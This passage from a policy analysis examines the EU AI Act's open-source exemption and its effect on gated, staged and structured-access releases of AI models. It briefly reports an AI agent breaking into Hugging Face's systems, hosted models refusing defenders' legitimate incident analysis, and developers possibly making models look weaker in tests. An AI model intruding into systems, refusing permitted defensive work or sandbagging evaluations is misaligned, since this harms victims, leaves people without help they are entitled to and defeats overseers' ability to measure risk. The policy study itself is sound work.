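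Muse Spark Open has about 42 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold if Meta trained it on more than about 40 trillion tokens. Meta used about that many for Llama 4 Scout, so the newer model is probably close to the threshold or above it. Its restrictive licence would then fit the prediction that developers drop licence limits only for smaller models. But Mistral gave a standard licence to Mistral Large 3, which has about 41 billion active parameters and would cross the threshold at nearly the same number of tokens.

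The exemption also cannot fully explain Nvidia's change. Nvidia adopted OpenMDW for Nemotron and also for robotics, simulation and quantum-computing models. Many of these other models are probably too narrow to count as general-purpose, so Nvidia would have none of the relevant duties for them under either licence.

Even a perfect split between models above and below the threshold would be weak evidence that the rules caused it, because Qiu and colleagues found that developers of stronger models prefer to keep them closed even without regulation. A better test is whether the same company began to treat its small and large models differently when the duties began. Alibaba had already removed restrictions from its smaller models by then, and Meta kept its restrictions. Among these companies, only Google clearly removed restrictions from smaller models after the duties began, with Gemma, but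 it published no open-weight model clearly above the threshold for comparison.

### What developers say about the Act

None of the reasons in the first table mentions an exemption. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked more systematically for references to the AI Act on Hugging Face. They searched over 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, then classified the matches by hand.

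Only 1,394 of the descriptions (0.033%) mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,012 were for models, and 955 of those briefly stated that the model complied or that someone else was responsible for compliance. Nine descriptions claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One of the nine relied on the model being below 10^23 operations, which would free its developer from the duties whether or not the model was open.

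Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers say nothing about the Act because they rely on the open-source exemption, but offer this only as a possible explanation. The study has no category for claims to the exemption and covers English text that names the Act. A developer who removed a gate to qualify for the exemption might never have written about it.

The study found one large developer that changed what it offered partly because of the Act. Stability AI withdrew Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, both older models, to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" in 2026 and to simplify its range. It did not loosen the models' terms.

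Developers' silence about the exemption is weak evidence that it has no effect. A company can expect some sympathy when it blames regulation for withdrawing a product, as Meta did with its European exclusion. It has much less reason to announce that it dropped an identity check to avoid paperwork. It can truthfully say that it wanted to help the community, even if the exemption was the deciding factor.

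Some developers asked for an exemption. In July 2023, the non-profit EleutherAI joined Hugging Face, GitHub and others in urging EU lawmakers to reduce the burden on open-source AI. EleutherAI already published its models openly, so it wanted to protect an existing practice and was not offering to abandon gated releases.

Apertus is perhaps the most informative case, because its developers resemble those most likely to respond to an openness exemption. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public, university-led research effort, trained the first version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Training took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, which is within the range where the exemption matters. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers still use a gated download that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. They have also published a summary of the training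 data and a document on transparency and copyright for the EU rules.

The project kept a light gate and also did much of the documentation. But transparency is one of its main purposes, so it would probably have written the documents anyway. Its gate may also be compatible with the exemption, depending on how the project uses the information it collects. A university group with less public funding and less interest in documentation could easily choose differently.

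Universities and non-profits hardly appear in the release histories. In Longpre and colleagues' 2025 figures, universities accounted for 9.2% of downloads and non-profits for 5.4%, but the study does not break down gating by type of developer.

### Leaks, competition and users

The LLaMA leak convincingly explains why Meta ended its researcher-only tier. When Meta explained the Llama 2 release, it emphasised innovation and did not say that the leak had forced the change, but the leak made another researcher-only release look much less useful. The leak does not explain why companies that never had such a tier later changed their licences.

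Competition from China explains more of the changes in 2025 than openness exemptions do. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT license on 20 January. Eleven days later, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models and needed a different strategy, and in March the company announced plans for what became gpt-oss. These events came months before the EU duties applied. A developer also gains less from restricting its own model when a rival's is free, because users who dislike the terms can switch.

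That pressure was still strong in 2026. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Lambert writes that without the October releases from Meta and the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) treats openness as a market strategy in this kind of contest and expects it to last.

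But competition does not always lead to fewer restrictions. Moonshot and Alibaba faced the same rivals in 2026 and asked for a share of hosting revenue or withheld weights.

User demand probably also helped standard licences spread, since companies' lawyers already know Apache and MIT and do not have to review new terms. Lambert thinks custom licences are an unnecessary risk for developers trying to win back users, though he also says licences have not so far determined which models people adopt.

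Users often ignore licence restrictions. Lambert notes that almost nobody complied with earlier demands to display a model's name. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the models they were adapted from. Where the two differed, the adapted model tended to have the more permissive licence. Gemma's licence, for example, most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Google's bans on certain uses.

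These explanations account for most of the changes without the exemption, and their timing fits better. But if rivals offer free substitutes and users ignore restrictions, a gate is worth less to its developer, so G − O falls and a smaller legal saving from the exemption is enough to make the developer choose an open release. The exemption may have added a little to a shift that was already under way, but such a small effect can't be distinguished from the others in these histories.

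### Staged and gated releases in 2026

Staged release continued after the EU duties began. Three of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 were available as hosted services, or to selected testers, before anyone could download them. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners tested it. Meta had already offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a service before it released Muse Spark Open, which Lambert thinks was probably a version of the same model with extra safety training.

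Safety was not always the main reason for the delay. Moonshot had so many customers that it stopped accepting new subscriptions after three days, and publishing the weights let other companies supply the computing power. Z.AI's two weeks of testing are closer to what advocates of staged release have in mind.

All three models also had commercial licence terms that would probably disqualify them from the EU exemption, so their developers gave up little or no legal relief by staging the release. A developer planning an Apache licence could have more to lose, because an early trial might trigger duties that an immediate open release would avoid. OpenAI released gpt-oss to everyone at once after delaying it for further safety tests that it could run internally. Four releases are far too few to establish a pattern, and the three staged models were stronger and more valuable than gpt-oss.

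Gated releases remain common when developers keep a model's weights private. Anthropic offered its Mythos models only to selected organisations, and OpenAI initially did the same with GPT-5.6. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, although the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first among all models at the time.

These companies lose no openness exemption by adding a gate, because their models would not qualify for one even without the gate. They are also large enough to vet customers and can earn money from limited access. Their behaviour fits the argument that exemptions discourage gates only when a developer is seriously considering open release, but it fits the commercial explanation equally well.

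Gated releases in 2026 also went to different groups than those in 2022 and 2023. Meta gave OPT-175B and LLaMA to academics who wanted to study the models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly admitted companies and institutions that wanted to use the models, and gave none of them the weights.

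## What staged and gated access can deliver, and how rules could give it credit

If openness exemptions displace some gated and staged releases, the loss depends on what those releases would have achieved. Gated access can keep out dangerous users, and staged release gives people time to find faults and prepare defences. Both work much better when the weights stay on the developer's servers. Many access schemes also give outside researchers less than they need.

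### What a developer can control through an interface

Shevlane's 2022 proposal for structured access combines use controls, which determine who may use a model and for what, with modification controls, which stop people from retraining the model or building a copy without those limits. A developer who publishes the weights gives up the modification controls.

Shevlane compares structured access to buying DNA from laboratories that screen each order. A biologist can get a harmless gene this way without owning a machine that could also make a dangerous one. Similarly, a company that hosts a model can reject some requests, limit how many each account may send, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Limiting requests also makes it harder to train a copy on the model's answers.

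Shevlane suggests that researchers study the internals of a hosted model by sending their analysis software to the developer, who runs it and returns the results. But many academic laboratories cannot afford to host a model. Shevlane therefore proposes a shared hub that would host models for many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. Without such a hub, a university may be able to afford only gated downloads, which stop restricting access once a recipient shares the file.

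One objection to structured access is that it gives developers too much power. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. People who already have money, data or legal authority may benefit most. Employees, for instance, cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss. This is a fair point, but having their own copy also frees people from depending on the developer, which is valuable in itself. The outside oversight that Shevlane recommends would help, but most gated releases today have none.

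### What outside researchers need

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access the work required. The papers were from five AI organisations or cited their work, so company research is probably overrepresented. The table combines their findings with what a hosted interface could provide.

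| Type of research | Access it commonly needs | Could a hosted interface provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: measuring what a model can do and how it behaves | Many automated queries, and sometimes fine-tuning | Yes |
| Robustness: making a model harder to trick or break | Probabilities of possible outputs, fine-tuning, and gradients (signals that show how changing the weights would change performance) | Mostly, with extra features |
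| Alignment: making a model follow its users' intentions | Flexible fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, and details of training | Partly |
| Interpretability: explaining how a model works internally | The ability to read and change weights and activations (the values a model computes as it processes an input) | Only in part, and some methods need the weights |

None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone. In nearly all of them, the researchers had internal access to the model or used an openly available one. Five of the 15 evaluation papers used only an API.

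Seven interviewees, all at universities, said that access often decided whether they pursued a project. One of them could not study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour without permission to fine-tune. Missing information about a model can also ruin a study that its interface allows. One researcher based a paper's explanation on the assumption that a model had gone through a particular kind of training, and learned after publication that it had not.

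Bucknall and Trager recommend a separate "research API" that shows output probabilities, allows fine-tuning, keeps old versions available and provides information about how each model was trained. Keeping an old version running costs the developer money but reveals no secrets.

Interpretability is the hardest case. One interviewee said that researchers in the field would "need everything". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, they suggest that outsiders could examine a model's internals through an API or on a visit to the company, while the weights stay on the company's servers. They acknowledge that this access might let someone work out the model's design or even reconstruct some of its weights.

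Some researchers also have less need for access to closed models than in 2023, when interviewees complained that the best open models could not do some of the things they wanted to study. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Researchers can therefore often use an open model if they can wait half a year, but not if they study the newest abilities or test models before release.

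If an exemption leads a developer to replace a researcher-only download with an open one, researchers can still download the model, and so can colleagues whom the developer might have rejected. The public loses the protection against misuse and the time to prepare. Researchers lose access only if the developer responds by closing the model.

### Who gets access, and on what terms

Recent evidence suggests that many academic schemes lower the price of ordinary access to AI models but don't provide more extensive access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes, six of them run by leading AI companies, on 19 September 2026. Eight offered credits or user accounts. These help with the cost of large experiments, which Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had complained about, but do not by themselves let researchers look inside a model.

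Five of the ten programmes accepted only certain types of institution. Six did not say how long access lasted, and seven did not report whether people used it or what they achieved. A company can therefore announce thousands of places for scientists without anyone knowing how much research they support.

Lavinda also reports that she obtained a workspace with 25 places, then asked her university for approval, as its AI policy required. After 18 days she had received only an automated receipt. This is a single case, and the university caused the delay, not the AI company. Still, if a law gave developers credit for every researcher they admitted, the company would have received credit for a team that could not yet start work.

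Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, often can only query a model and read its answers, and they get little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had a week or less with two of Anthropic's 2025 models. In that time they can find obvious faults, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

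Researchers may also have to accept limits on what they publish. Bucknall and Trager suggest sharing sensitive details only with trusted researchers who agree to keep them confidential, and acknowledge that this could prevent some results from being published. American universities have another reason to refuse such restrictions, because accepting them can bring their findings under export controls.

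Several proposals would give companies less control over these terms. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that developers offer safe harbours, which protect researchers who look for faults in good faith, and fast appeals when a company blocks an account. It also recommends that policymakers create an access programme with an independent intermediary. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that a neutral third party could decide which uses to allow, and that governments could require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them.

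An independent body would not stop governments from cutting off access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that, after the US export order of June 2026, the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to an early version of Mythos, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. If ENISA had held the weights, it could have kept using the model.

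### What a delay can achieve

Mythos is the best recent example of what a restricted stage can do. Anthropic withheld it from the public in April 2026 to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026). Within about six weeks, the company and roughly 50 partners had used it to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In early June the company invited about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its requirements first. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public.

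The count comes from Anthropic, which said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become slower than finding them. Maintainers had patched some of the most serious flaws, including a set in Linux that let an attacker take complete control of a machine, but attackers could still exploit the unpatched ones. Even so, defenders had two months with a tool that was not yet public, which is what advocates of staging hope for.

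An open-weight developer would find this harder to repeat. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could have extended the restricted stage if patching had gone badly, and it could still change the safeguards after the public release. An open-weight developer must finish its preparations before publishing the weights. If it gives testers copies, it also risks a leak like LLaMA's. Even a developer that keeps its weights secure may have less time than it planned, because outsiders can build their own version, as they did with GPT-2.

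Gates can also shut out defenders when they are responding to an attack. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then completed the analysis by running Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey, who recounts the incident, suggests that providers could create an emergency mode for responders they have identified. That would be another gated tier, one that gives responders more access than the public has.

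### When withholding a model helps

Commey's model, used earlier in the case against exemptions to estimate the value of early access, also shows when restricting an AI model helps at all. It includes sophisticated attackers such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easily available, and many defenders. If the developer restricts the AI model, the sophisticated attackers and the defenders look for substitutes. Both might use its answers to copy its abilities or wait for a rival to publish something similar, and the attackers might also steal the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone gets the AI model at once.

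Each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute, at a yearly rate λ. Let ρ be the discount rate, which makes later years count for less. The discounted time that a group can expect to have the capability under restriction is:

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Commey's baseline uses a discount rate (ρ) of 0.35 and assumes that sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 and defenders at 0.70. If the developer publishes, both groups have the capability for 2.86 discounted years. Restriction reduces this to 2.09 years for the attackers, a loss of 0.77, and to 1.90 for the defenders, a loss of 0.95. The paper's main result is that restriction delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers whenever the attackers find substitutes faster.

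Restriction may still be the better policy. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so publishing gives them almost the full benefit of the model, and the developer cannot reverse it. In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives the point at which the balance changes. Suppose sophisticated attackers had no way to find a substitute. Let θ be society's yearly net loss from publishing the model in that case, divided by the yearly harm these attackers do once they have it. If θ is between 0 and 1, permanent restriction is better than publishing only when the attackers' rate is below:

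λ\* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

If θ were 0.6, for example, λ\* would be 0.525, and restriction would help if sophisticated attackers needed more than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is above 1, because casual misuse would do great harm, restriction is better no matter how quickly those attackers find one.

The full model adds the option of early access for selected defenders. Other things equal, publishing with safeguards does best when casual misuse is moderate, and early access does best when such misuse is more serious. Permanent restriction does best when misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. Permanent restriction was the best option in 2.5% of the cases with the least misuse and 38.2% of those with the most.

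When the delay is short, the speed of the defenders matters most. With Commey's baseline values, a three-month head start gives a selected defender about a 42% chance of putting protections in place before attackers get the capability. Doubling the rate at which attackers find substitutes lowers that chance only to 38%. But if defenders needed one month on average to act, instead of nearly five, the chance would rise to about 89%. So developers should choose early users who can act quickly. Commey also recommends tying the delay to milestones such as tested patches.

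The values are illustrative, and nobody has measured how long attackers take. The model also assumes that selected defenders never leak their copies, which favours early access to weights. It gives good reason to doubt that every delay helps, but a regulator cannot use it to set the length of a particular delay.

### Relief that rises with the access given

Lawmakers could reduce the penalty on gates by giving gated releases part of the relief that open ones get. Let s be the share of the compliance cost C that the law removes for a gated release. A developer that prefers its gate would then drop it only if:

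**(1 − s)C > G − O**

The university laboratory in the worked example valued its gate at 50 and faced a C of 100, so it would keep the gate if s were above one half. Among the 100 invented developers, whose gate values were spread evenly up to 1,000, an s of 0.6 would reduce the number who switch from about ten to four. Developers that prefer full openness would not add a gate, because they already get more relief without one. Some closed developers might start admitting researchers.

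To set s, regulators would need a scale of access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators can query the model and get minimal information about it. At the middle level, they can also fine-tune the model, see part of its internals and get much more information. At the highest, they can see all of the internals and get comprehensive information. Lawmakers might remove 20%, 40% and 60% of the cost at these levels, although Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to describe safety testing, not to calculate relief.

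A company could exploit such a scale by giving one friendly laboratory full access for a week, so the rule would also need a minimum number of independent users and a minimum period of access. Companies might also group several models together and claim the relief that only the most open one deserved. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) foresee a similar problem in *AI Model Registries*, which proposes a national register of advanced models that would record how open each one is. They would require all models registered as one family to have the same open-source status.

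Checking all this could easily cost more than the relief is worth. If C is €20,000, a 40% reduction saves a developer €8,000, and a few days of legal advice and form-filling could cost that much. Lawmakers could instead waive particular duties in obvious cases. For instance, a developer whose licence bans everyone from building products on its model has little reason to write documentation for companies that do so.

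### Relief for verified-researcher tiers

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a verified-access programme for advanced models that are too dangerous to publish but useful to science. Only researchers with suitable credentials could download the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite the US genetic database dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which share sensitive health data only with trusted users and require them to meet security standards. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights.

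In the EU, relief from documentation requirements would do little to advance this proposal, because the models that Özcan and colleagues have in mind would mostly count as systemic-risk models, which get no openness exemption. Regulators could instead encourage verified access to these models by counting it as a way to reduce risk.

Regulatory relief could matter more for smaller models, such as a university's general-purpose model with one hazardous ability. To help, the relief would have to let the developer ban redistribution. The EU already allows identity checks on an exempt model, but any approved user can then post the weights publicly. Companies that restrict a model to protect large revenues would hardly respond to the relief, because it would save them too little.

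The main danger is that companies would call their customers researchers, admit their friends and turn away critics. The law could require companies to publish their criteria, give reasons for each refusal and give up any veto over results. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's research could weigh each request. Lawmakers would also have to decide who qualifies for access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, for independent evaluators and for cybersecurity defenders. A tier limited to academics would exclude a hospital's security team, while one open to every "defender" would include many ordinary businesses.

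Someone has to pay for the vetting. If a board received 300 applications a year and spent four hours on each, it would need about two-thirds of one full-time employee, plus people to hear appeals and inspect security. Özcan and colleagues expect developers to fund the access systems, which large companies can afford but a small laboratory may not. Regulators could reduce the work by accepting institutions that already hold approval to handle sensitive health data. Shevlane's hub would reduce it further and keep the weights in one place, but a government or foundation would probably have to fund it.

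### A staging period that counts as open

The law could also treat a model as open from the start of a trial if its developer commits to publishing it soon afterwards. For example, a developer could test a model with selected users for up to 90 days while owing only the duties that would apply after an open release. In the earlier example of a three-month trial with 40 researchers, the developer would no longer need full documentation during the trial.

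This would mainly help developers who already plan to publish. They are also the ones most likely to skip a trial to save a small legal cost. The public would give up very little, because the model would have 40 users and would lack a file for regulators for only three months. California's SB 53 already does something similar by not counting access for evaluation as deployment.

The 90-day limit is somewhat arbitrary. It is well below the 264 days that Commey counts for GPT-2 and well above the 11 for Kimi K3. A much shorter limit would leave little time to fix what testers find, since a thorough evaluation alone can take 20 business days.

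Some companies would present a commercial launch as a trial. Moonshot, for instance, sold access to Kimi K3 before it published the weights. The law could exclude paid access, limit the number of users and allow only one trial for each initial training run, so that a company could not get a new trial period with every new version. A developer that missed the deadline would have to provide the full documentation and perhaps pay a fine.

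But a fine could push a developer to publish a model it has just found to be dangerous. If the fine is F, a developer whose trial reveals a serious problem must choose between publishing the model, which yields O, and keeping it restricted, which yields G − C − F. A larger fine therefore makes publishing more attractive. The law should waive the fine for a developer that reports the danger to the regulator, keeps the model restricted and then writes the documentation. Some companies might exaggerate a danger to escape the fine, but they would still have to write the documentation.

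This would be the easiest of these designs to administer. The developer would send the regulator a notice with a publication date, and an official would check on that date whether the weights were public. In the EU, the Commission might achieve part of this without new legislation by stating in its guidelines that a short, unpaid trial does not place a model on the market.

### Exemptions based on risk

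If a developer's duties depended only on how dangerous its model was, C would be the same however the developer released the model, and adding a gate would not reduce its relief. Özcan and colleagues support a similar principle, that open release should be allowed in proportion to demonstrated safety. They want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds. Developers could then present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model meets the required standard.

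Measuring risk is expensive. For open weights, an evaluation must include attempts to fine-tune the model for harm, because users can do the same. A small laboratory could find this much harder than writing the documentation it now hopes to avoid. Regulators could reduce the burden by first screening models on training compute. McKernon and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on data about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. The lower threshold would catch some specialised models that the EU's rules on general-purpose models leave out.

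Developers could respond by stopping just below a threshold or by making a model look weaker in tests than it is. The notch would therefore move, affecting how developers train and test models instead of whether they use gates. Capability is also an incomplete measure of risk. Commey points out that two equally capable models may call for different releases if attackers can easily replace only one of them.

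Supporters of openness would object that developers would no longer gain anything by publishing their models. Low-risk closed models would also be exempt from documentation duties, so businesses that built on them would know less about what they were using. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing safety duties on risk and writing separate rules for transparency. For example, they could exempt any developer that publishes full technical documentation from preparing further files for regulators, whether or not it restricts access to the weights. A university that published this documentation could then vet everyone who downloads its model without taking on extra legal duties. A company that published only the weights would still have to explain how it trained them.
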